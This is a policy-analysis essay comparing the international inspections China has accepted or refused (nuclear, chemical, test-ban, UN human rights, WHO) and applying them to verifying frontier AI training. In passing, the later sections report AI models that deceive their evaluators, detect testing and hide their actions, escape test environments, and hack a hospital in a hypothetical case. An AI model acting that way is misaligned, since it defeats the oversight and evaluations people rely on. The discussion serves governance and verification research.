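The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make bombs. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, including China, have no such duty. All five have opened some civilian plants to inspection anyway, partly because other countries complained that the treaty discriminated against them. China was the last to offer. In 1985 its delegate surprised the agency's annual conference by promising to open some plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

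The resulting agreement, which appears in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), leaves China with a lot of control:

- China draws up a list of civilian facilities and can add or remove sites as it sees fit. The agency chooses from the list.
- Inspectors compare China's accounts of its nuclear material with their own measurements to find out whether any is missing.
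- China can object to individual inspectors, though the agency's board can step in if repeated refusals hold up the inspections.
- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. China can keep especially sensitive designs on its own territory and have inspectors read them there.
- The agency cannot pass what it learns to other governments. It can publish a summary only if its board decides to and China agrees.
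- China can withdraw material from inspection by notifying the agency, and either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

China has put 30 facilities forward for inspection, according to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). But only one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China were under safeguards in 2024, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which took its figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual report. The agency does not publish the number of inspections. By comparison, France reported ten visits to three sites that year. The small number of Chinese sites probably reflects the agency's priorities more than Chinese reluctance. Inspections cannot keep the bomb from a country that already has it, so the agency spends little on inspecting such countries. It had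 only one American site under safeguards in 2024.

China also has an Additional Protocol, a supplement the agency devised after Iraq turned out to have hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. The standard version gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places so that they can look for undeclared activity. In March 2002, China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring a protocol into force. But *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) found that China's version drops all the articles on complementary access and wide-area environmental sampling. It also limits China's reports to activities that involve countries without nuclear weapons. Russia made similar cuts. The United States kept the full text but can exclude anything of direct national security significance without giving a reason.

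China's nuclear inspections are therefore weaker evidence of openness than the list of 30 facilities suggests. They show that Beijing will let foreigners measure what is inside a sensitive plant if it has chosen the plant and the findings stay confidential, but not how many warheads China has or whether it is making more. China can also have a reason to accept inspections when it wants foreign technology. Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains that a foreign company supplying nuclear technology may ask China to put the plant on the list, which Chinese authorities must approve. Suppliers usually ask only when the items are more sensitive.

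### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more demanding because it applies the same rules to every member. Each country declares its relevant plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides which ones to inspect. For ordinary chemical plants, the choice is partly random. The OPCW gives five days' notice, and inspectors normally stay no more than a day. They check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making weapons chemicals. The company can protect trade secrets, and the OPCW keeps inspection reports confidential.

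China had received 701 of these inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at 710 by March 2025. The number is high partly because the industry is large. In a statement to the OPCW that July, China (2025) said that it had the world's largest chemical industry and paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget. Some of the 193 inspections at other sites by the end of 2024 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War, which Beijing has its own reasons to want inspected.

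Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected country can cover up equipment or restrict access to particular rooms, but it cannot refuse the inspection. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether Beijing would comply if, say, Washington named a Chinese military laboratory.

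In May 1997, less than a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, Washington sanctioned several Chinese people and companies for allegedly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. China objected but went on to accept hundreds of OPCW inspections, which counts against the view that Beijing shuts inspectors out when it expects sanctions. But American officials had relied on their own intelligence, so Beijing had no reason to think that the OPCW's inspectors were supplying evidence for sanctions.

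Beijing is less willing to let the OPCW assign blame. In 2018 China voted against giving the organisation power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but most members supported the change. The 2025 white paper still opposes attempts to bypass the convention's own investigation mechanism.

### The test-ban talks

Formal talks on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions ran from January 1994 to August 1996, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Negotiators agreed that a worldwide network of stations would monitor for explosions and that inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event. They disagreed about what evidence could justify a visit and how many countries had to approve it.

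The United States wanted to use its own intelligence, such as satellite images. China objected for two main reasons. First, a country with the best satellites could accuse others far more easily than they could accuse it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* records this argument but attributes it only to "some states". Second, a government might invent or exaggerate a suspicion to get its inspectors into a military site that had nothing to do with nuclear testing. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes possible abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm late in the talks.

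Bad intelligence led the United States to accuse the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran in the summer of 1993. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. The United States refused to apologise. Seven months before the accusation, China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. In the later nuclear test-ban talks, it insisted that an inspection should need a large majority's approval. The *Yinhe* incident may help explain the change, although nuclear test sites are also more secret than most chemical plants.

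China was more open to monitoring equipment that belonged to all members. It proposed adding satellites to the international network, which would have given everyone the same pictures. The other negotiators thought this would cost too much.

Both sides compromised in the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). A country may use its own intelligence to request an inspection if it obtained the information in a way consistent with international law, including respect for sovereignty. At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must then approve the request, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, while a simple majority would have been 26. The council can also make a country pay for an inspection if its request was frivolous or abusive.

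China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The treaty has never come into force, so nobody has been able to request an inspection. Its monitoring network exists anyway, and China has cooperated with it, but slowly. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, and six of the stations had been certified by April 2026. The sixth, in Kunming, was certified in August 2025, almost 29 years after China signed.

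### The UN and Xinjiang

UN human rights officials need a country's invitation to investigate there, and China has sometimes given one. In late 2005, after a decade of negotiations, it let the UN's investigator on torture, Manfred Nowak, visit prisons in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. He could interview prisoners in private, though security officials obstructed some of the work. He reported that torture was declining but still widespread.

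The UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, visited China in May 2022, having asked for access to Xinjiang since 2018. Beijing wanted a friendly visit and said it would not accept an investigation based on a presumption of guilt. Bachelet spent two of the six days in Xinjiang, where she saw a prison and a former training centre. Officials accompanied her throughout her stay in the region, and she could not speak to any Uyghurs then in detention or to their families. She told reporters that the visit "was not an investigation". Chinese media presented it as support for the government's account.

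Bachelet's office, OHCHR, had already gathered most of the material for its assessment without going to Xinjiang. It gave Beijing a draft to comment on. Chinese diplomats asked other governments to help prevent publication, and Bachelet said she had received a letter from about 40 countries opposing it. The office published the assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended, along with China's reply of more than 120 pages. Beijing accused the office of relying on lies from anti-China forces and of interfering in China's internal affairs.

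That October the United States, Britain and several other countries asked the UN Human Rights Council to hold a debate on the assessment. The Council rejected the request by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China's ambassador warned developing countries that they could be the next targets, and many members with large Muslim populations, including Indonesia and Pakistan, voted with China. A debate would not have sent anyone to Xinjiang or required Beijing to hand over documents, so China's opposition cannot have been only about access to its territory. China also wanted to keep the findings from gaining more attention and authority.

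Two other cases suggest that Beijing does not rule out all discussion of human rights. China takes part in the Council's regular review of every UN member, most recently in January 2024. Other governments criticise its record in public, but every country goes through the same process and can decline recommendations. In May 2024 China invited Alena Douhan, the UN's expert on unilateral sanctions, who travelled to Xinjiang and afterwards called for the sanctions to be lifted. Beijing could have expected that conclusion from her earlier work. It seems to have judged Bachelet's assessment and Douhan's visit largely by their likely findings.

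### The origins of COVID-19

In May 2020 China supported a WHO resolution that called for research into where the COVID-19 virus came from. The terms of the first study gave Chinese scientists a large part in it. In January 2021 a team of international experts flew to Wuhan to work with an equal number of Chinese experts. Chinese researchers had done much of the analysis before the team arrived. The foreign experts asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries.

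The joint report, published that March, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. In July he proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area of the first known cases. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, rejected the plan as disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science. Zeng denied that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and cited patients' privacy as a reason for not sharing raw data. The Chinese government wanted the search to move on to other countries.

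By then the dispute was political and legal as well as scientific. The US state of Missouri had sued China over the pandemic, and in May 2021 President Biden had given American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on its origins. An audit that found poor safety practices would have embarrassed China even if it found no trace of the virus. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied the genetic sequences and laboratory safety information the group had requested.

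### Comparing the cases

| Case and China's response | Who else faced the same rules | Main question | Control over access | Control over findings | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards: accepted | Other nuclear-weapon states have similar deals | Is material missing? | China lists sites, the IAEA picks | China can block publication | Report to the UN |
| Chemical inspections: accepted | All members | Do plants match their declarations? | The OPCW picks | Confidential reports | Collective measures |
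| Test-ban inspections: accepted after changes | All members | Was there a nuclear explosion? | 30 of 51 votes | Report to all members | Collective measures |
| Bachelet's visit: accepted with limits | Nobody | Human rights in general | China | Bachelet | Sanctions already in place |
| UN assessment and debate: opposed | Nobody | Did China commit abuses? | Little access needed | The UN | More sanctions |
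| First WHO study: accepted | Nobody at first | Where did the virus come from? | Largely China | Joint report | Blame and lawsuits |
| Second WHO plan: refused | Nobody for the laboratory audits | The same, including a possible leak | The WHO wanted audits | Mainly the WHO | Blame and lawsuits |

The two WHO studies are the most useful comparison because they concerned the same subject and city and were only a few months apart. China accepted the study in which its own experts held the data and helped write the conclusions, but refused the one in which outsiders would have audited its laboratories. This suggests that control matters a great deal to China, although American suspicion of the laboratories had also grown between the two studies.

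A fixed technical scope and control over the findings best distinguish the inspections China has accepted from the investigations it has refused. Nuclear and chemical inspections address a narrow question that both sides settled in advance, and the answers are confidential. An inspector who finds unsafe working conditions at a chemical plant has no authority to write a report about labour rights. Bachelet's office and the WHO, by contrast, could follow the evidence into new subjects and publish what they found. Control over the choice of sites matters less than it may appear, since the OPCW chooses which chemical plants to visit.

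Reciprocity only partly explains which inspections China has accepted. It accepted Bachelet's visit and the first WHO study although no other country was facing the same scrutiny, and it fought over the test-ban inspections although they would apply to every country. The prospect of sanctions explains its choices least well. China kept receiving chemical inspectors after the American sanctions of 1997, while the later WHO plan it rejected threatened its reputation more than its trade. But none of the inspections it accepted was a known source of evidence for American sanctions, so these cases don't show how Beijing would react to one that was.

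These conclusions rest on only seven decisions in five disputes. The investigations China refused were public, open-ended and likely to assign blame, so it is hard to tell which of these features Beijing minded most. Timing may also explain the difference. China agreed to the nuclear, chemical and test-ban rules between 1988 and 1998, when it was poorer and wanted to join international institutions. The refusals date from 2021 and 2022, under Xi Jinping. A more powerful and suspicious government might now reject inspections that its predecessors accepted, even though it still honours the old agreements.

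### Where frontier training would fall

An agreement on frontier training would probably apply the same rules to American and Chinese laboratories, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does to chemical plants. But the weaker side can find equal rules unattractive. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs considers it neither fair nor realistic to ask China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, because China's arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so Beijing could make the same argument about AI. The argument would be weaker if the agreement stopped the leading American laboratories from pulling further ahead.

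How much inspectors could see would depend on the method of verification. Checking a data centre's computing records against its chips is much like checking a nuclear plant's accounts against its uranium. Reviewing an AI laboratory's training data would be closer to the audits that China refused in Wuhan, since inspectors could come across almost anything.

Access would be harder to settle. China could not just list its data centres, as it did with nuclear plants, because it could train a forbidden model in a building it had left off the list. An agreement would need a way to inspect undeclared sites. The first sign of a hidden data centre might well come from an American satellite, which would reopen the 1996 argument about intelligence and voting rules. The 30-vote compromise would be little help in an agreement between two countries. The two sides would need a third party to decide whether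 a suspicion justified a visit, or a fixed number of inspections that each could demand without giving a reason.

Negotiators could copy the IAEA's rules on publication. Inspectors would then report only whether a laboratory had kept to the agreement, and China could veto the release of anything else. The rules would not cover what governments learn by other means, as the US has by testing Chinese models that anyone can download.

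Frontier training differs most from the cases China has accepted when it comes to sanctions, because Washington already restricts chips, the main thing inspectors would count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using this restriction as an incentive. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier training, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. China has accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear plants, which it puts on its list for inspection at a foreign supplier's request. But Belfield's scheme builds on American export controls, and in its 2026 nuclear report the Foreign Ministry objects to using non-proliferation as a tool for "decoupling" and unilateral sanctions. Access to chips would also be unreliable unless Washington agreed to limit its other lists, since BIS could still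 list a laboratory that had passed every inspection.

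## Whether Beijing fears oversight as a route to scrutiny at home

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that foreign checks on frontier training would expose how China governs AI at home, or that such checks would interfere in China's internal affairs. An obscure speech or journal article may contain such a remark. But Foreign Ministry spokespeople did not make either argument when reporters asked them about AI risks and talks with Washington in the autumn of 2026. The fourth link of the channel hypothesis, that Beijing resists oversight because it fears this exposure, is therefore an inference.

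Even Beijing's resistance to oversight is hard to observe, because Washington does not seem to have publicly asked to inspect a Chinese AI laboratory. Beijing has not volunteered for inspection either, but that could be because it is afraid or because nobody has made an offer worth answering.

### What officials and scholars have said

The closest thing to a direct statement is Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing argues that global AI governance should respect sovereign states' right to choose a model that suits their national conditions, and not force "a single regulatory template" on them. Qing also wants governments to begin with low-sensitivity subjects, and suggests climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services, but does not list frontier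 training.

The passage about templates concerns the rules a state adopts. A state could regulate its laboratories in its own way and still let others check that no training run had exceeded an agreed limit. Someone who already believed the channel hypothesis could nonetheless read the passage as a polite way of keeping outsiders away from the laboratories.

Qing gives a different reason for starting small, which is that rival blocs make a broad agreement unlikely soon. The essay blames "individual countries", a common Chinese way of referring to the United States, for destroying trust with export controls and exclusive clubs. It says cooperation has suffered in areas including joint risk assessment, which is closer to oversight than anything on the low-sensitivity list. Qing presents such assessment as worthwhile but obstructed by geopolitics. The list may be more diplomatic than practical,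 since public health monitoring was a sensitive subject when the WHO wanted to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

The same essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing argues that no country could manage such risks alone. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran this warning again in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), without the passages on sovereignty and low-sensitivity projects. Party theorists would be unlikely to promote talk of losing control in their own journal if they regarded it as a Western pretext for meddling, though an essay in *Qiushi* is not a negotiating position.

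The Foreign Ministry has used less dramatic language. On 15 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Two weeks later, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, a foreign reporter asked whether Beijing was moving from its broad approach, which includes ethical guidelines, towards Washington's narrower interest in safety and early warning. Guo did not answer directly. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he supported further talks as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Respect could include leaving China's domestic arrangements alone, but Chinese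 diplomats use the word so broadly that it may not mean that here.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This fits awkwardly with Qing's objection to a single template. Perhaps Beijing wants a few common rules that each country applies in its own way, though that would leave open who checks whether they do.

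In November a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI, according to China News Service's *Foreign Ministry: Both Sides in Communication on Presidential Meeting* (2026). Mao was objecting to China's exclusion from technology rather than to outside inspection.

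Chinese scholars have objected to some models of oversight for reasons that need not involve policing at home. In *Beyond the Nuclear Technology Analogy Trap*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who teach international affairs in Shanghai, warn against simply copying nuclear controls. They argue that the comparison overlooks how differently nuclear technology and AI work, and that a Cold War picture of two rivals leaves out everyone else with a stake in AI. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, treats American talk of existential risk as partly strategic, because it presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

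Other sources are more encouraging. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, recommend starting with technical safety standards, which they call "the lowest common denominator among states". A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* describes expert talks on loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures, and says that many experts on both sides have similar worries whatever their politics.

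### How safety and censorship overlap

The best indirect evidence for the channel hypothesis is how Chinese regulators define safety. After the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and information control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in debates about AI it has often referred to public order. Regulators mostly want to know whether a model obeys the state's content rules and avoids politically sensitive topics, and laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with those demands.

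A Chinese laboratory's regulator treats preventing dangerous answers and censoring political ones as one subject, so an inspector who asked how the laboratory keeps its model safe might receive records of censorship. The test results could include a question about making a virus, followed by one about the Tiananmen Square protests. The laboratory would have to separate the two kinds of test to hand over the first answer and withhold the second.

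The same mixture appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee's latest guide to AI risks. TC260 warns that models may deceive the people testing them. It also warns that false or biased training data can distort a model's values and cause it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content. If negotiators based an international check of training data on this framework, the check would cover political material unless they removed it.

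China's AI regulators also have close ties to its propaganda officials. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the Cyberspace Administration since 2018, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Foreign inspectors who needed the regulator's help would be dealing with an agency whose main job is to control information.

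These facts support the third link of the hypothesis, that oversight could reveal something about domestic AI governance, much better than they support the fourth. They do not show that officials have noticed the danger and are acting on it. A regulator who thinks of safety as control over content may just be uninterested in foreign experts who want to talk about runaway AI. Graylin likewise expected proposals about loss of control to get little support, and thought cooperation against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

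Part of this account is already out of date, because the narrow definition that Graylin heard in Shanghai no longer describes everything regulators publish. Triolo, writing elsewhere in the same publication, found that Chinese thinking about safety had changed greatly in a year. The 2025 version of TC260's framework already covered loss of control. In the 2026 version, the committee writes that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and asks whether people will be able to keep up. Regulators can have this concern and still spend most of their time on political content.

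Beijing's August 2026 ban on dealings with American supply-chain auditors is better evidence of official thinking, because the Commerce Ministry punished people for supplying information. Seven weeks later, the ministry announced that China and the United States had held talks on AI.

### Standards, talks and inspections

The first China-US dialogue on AI took place in the United States as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing had announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the presidents' summit in May, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society published its analysis. The two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's state visit in September, and the next round of talks was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish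 AI dialogue* (2026).

Beijing was therefore keener to talk than Washington, at least in public. That is evidence against a general fear of discussing AI risks with Americans. It is much weaker evidence against a fear of inspection, because a government can talk for years without disclosing anything. The incident channel may also let Beijing disclose little. If a Chinese model broke into a hospital's computers in another country, Beijing could decide whether to mention it and how much to explain, unless the two governments had agreed on a duty to report such events.

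Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai brought up, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA, possibly with a link to the UN. Graylin calls this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he encountered. But the comparison is ambiguous because the IAEA both publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which governments mostly apply themselves, and sends inspectors to account for nuclear material. Graylin's contacts wanted a standard, but he does not report that they wanted inspectors, and they could not commit Beijing to either.

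For example, the two governments might agree on a test of whether a model deceives its evaluators. They could then cooperate to very different degrees:

1. Each government tells its laboratories to use the test.
2. Each government supervises the test at home and sends the results abroad.
3. Foreign evaluators run the test on a copy of the model.
4. Foreign evaluators visit the laboratory to confirm that the copy is genuine and examine how the laboratory trained it.

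China's proposals for common standards and mutual recognition of safety assessments fit steps 1 and 2. Foreigners already carry out step 3 on Chinese models with public weights, without asking Beijing. Step 4, inspection, is the most likely to reveal a police contract. Neither the official statements of autumn 2026 nor the support that Graylin heard in Shanghai extends to it.

One session at the Shanghai conference explored how far governments could get without step 4. The speakers drew on private international law, which determines whose rules apply when countries' laws differ, and on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Two governments that distrust each other could use the same terms for AI incidents, reporting form and tests without changing their own laws. This would suit a government that wanted to keep its domestic AI governance private, but it would also suit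 almost any two rivals with different laws.

Framework 3.0 is no more explicit about foreign inspectors. TC260 wrote it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). An official researcher quoted in China National Radio's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. For dealings with other countries, the experts in that report recommend dialogue and compatible rules. In its principles, TC260 calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic AI risks and for cooperation through WAICO. National safety guides seldom invite foreign inspectors, so the lack of an invitation here means little.

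However, the framework contains a good technical argument for inspection. TC260 criticises closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because outsiders struggle to audit their safety mechanisms. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and hid what they had done, and models that broke out of test environments into real systems. If a model can cheat on a test, a result sent from Beijing to Washington is less reliable, and Washington has a reason to ask for more than test results. Triolo explains that serious evaluators need a model's internal design, data on its internal activity and copies saved at different stages of training. A standard strict enough to catch a deceptive model would push both governments towards step 4.

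The complaint about closed models mainly concerns American companies, since most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. The Asia Society describes Chinese researchers who argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and Americans who hear this as a request for sensitive technology. If Washington offered access on the condition that Beijing do the same, Beijing's reply would be better evidence on the fourth link than anything available now.

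### Rival explanations

Beijing could have several other reasons to keep inspectors out. Most would lead to somewhat different behaviour, though more than one could apply.

| Possible reason | What Beijing would do if this mattered most |
|---|---|
| Scrutiny of domestic AI governance | Accept chip counts, but resist reviews of training data and political answers |
| Military secrecy | Open civilian laboratories, even ones that serve the police, but exclude military users |
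| Trade secrets | Respond to objections from laboratories that also guard their data from Chinese agencies |
| Chip supplies | Resist chip counts most, and less so as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's |
| Doubt about Washington | Accept the same checks from a body that Washington does not control |
| Fear of a freeze | Resist limits on training more than disclosure about it |
| No competent agency | Make slow progress on every AI subject, sensitive or not |

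China kept its military sites out of nuclear inspections and would almost certainly want to do the same with AI. If military secrecy were the only obstacle to inspections, one would expect China to offer to open laboratories that work for the police but not for the army, and it has not. It would also be hard to tell which laboratories matter to the military. According to the Asia Society, the military has had groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an since 2018 that look for commercial technology it could use, so a laboratory with no military contract may already interest them.

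Qing's essay slightly supports this explanation over the channel hypothesis. It names the control of military AI as an area where distrust has stalled cooperation, and it does not mention policing. Washington's behaviour also supports this explanation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a benchmark for AI hacking abilities that is classified because its thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. Some secrecy about frontier models is evidently normal for a military power, even one with no surveillance programme in Xinjiang to hide.

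Chinese companies guard their data even from their own government. The National Data Administration, created in 2023 to build a national data market, reportedly met resistance when officials tried to take stock of what companies held, even though no foreigners were involved. Publishing a model's weights does not remove the concern about trade secrets, because a laboratory can still keep its training data and methods private.

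But Beijing can overrule companies, and it already makes them submit to security assessments. Graylin also reports that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could count against them there. A government willing to put its companies at that disadvantage could probably make them accept inspectors too, if it wanted an agreement badly enough. Trade secrets may explain why laboratories would lobby against inspection, but they explain less convincingly why Beijing would side with them.

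The hypothesis that Beijing fears oversight as a route to scrutiny at home fits chip supplies least well, because counting chips threatens smugglers and companies that quietly rent chips abroad far more than it threatens the police.

Outside inspections could threaten Chinese laboratories' access to chips. Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If inspectors confirmed such an arrangement, Washington could try to close it off. TC260's framework lists foreign export controls alongside software back doors and stolen model weights as security risks to AI, so officials are clearly worried about the supply of chips.

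Beijing has neither offered a chip count nor publicly refused one, so its conduct doesn't yet settle the question. Some of the most sensitive hardware is outside China, where another government would decide whether to admit inspectors. Huawei planned to release its full Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. If laboratories moved their training to such machines and Beijing then became more open to chip counts, that would be good evidence that the chips had been its concern.

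Doubt about Washington is the only explanation on the list that Graylin heard from Chinese contacts themselves, and they had some grounds for it. The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to their reliance on generalist diplomats, so the episode may reflect weak institutions more than bad faith.

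Distrust of Washington is probably not Beijing's only reservation about inspections. If it were, Beijing should be comfortable with the same checks from somebody else. Yet WAICO, which Washington has not joined, has no reported inspection role, although few of its members have frontier laboratories, so inspectors would have little to do outside China. The UN would not have that drawback, though Washington would have a say there too. Chinese officials praise the UN's role without suggesting that it should inspect anyone.

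In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Asked about this, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

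Amodei's appeal, as the article describes it, involved no inspectors, so fear of exposure cannot easily explain the reply. Fear of a freeze is a better explanation, especially if Beijing expected a voluntary American pause to turn into pressure on China. Guo may also have been objecting to claims that China's position in AI endangers US national security, which a presenter on the state television programme *News 1+1* (2026) attributed to American technology executives. Beijing could call such claims fear-mongering whatever it thought of a slowdown.

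Other official texts put development first. TC260 calls innovation its top priority, although it also wants to prevent catastrophic risks. Guo called for better safeguards a day after the remark about fear-mongering, so Beijing seems to distinguish between making AI safer and making it slower. That distinction explains less well why the Chinese statements of that autumn do not propose requiring laboratories to report large training runs, since a reporting rule without a cap would not by itself slow anyone down. Beijing may suspect that if Washington knew the size of Chinese training runs, it would know where to set a limit.

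China may also lack an agency that could negotiate an inspection agreement and carry it out. The Asia Society found that no Chinese body combines expertise in frontier AI risks with authority over the ministries, the police and the army. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country at some international meetings, is a network of institutions and does not test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, which would make cooperation with American officials awkward. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill, but it builds its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it could make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over an unreleased model.

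Framework 3.0 does not fill this gap. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained on *News 1+1* that it is guidance rather than binding law, although regulators can use it as a benchmark. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told state media that China still lacked regular specialist testing of whether training data is contaminated and how strong models' safeguards are. The government would have trouble organising such testing for foreigners when it cannot yet do it reliably for itself.

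Washington has much the same weakness. CAISI knows how to evaluate models but cannot order a company to submit one. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side of the talks in 2024, and trade negotiators held the first round in 2026. Neither group could tell the Chinese police or army what to show a visitor. Some of the apparent reluctance may therefore reflect the lack of anyone with the power to agree. Unlike the channel hypothesis, this explains why progress is slow even on subjects such as biological risks, where the two governments have similar interests.

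Beijing could create such an agency, and its choice of body would affect how much inspectors threatened domestic AI governance. The Cyberspace Administration is an obvious candidate because it already reviews models before release. But its staff help enforce the political rules, so they would have professional reasons to stop foreigners from reading the files. A technical body with no part in censorship would have less to protect and could more easily hand over only computing records. The Asia Society recommends watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the UN, joins the Chinese delegation.
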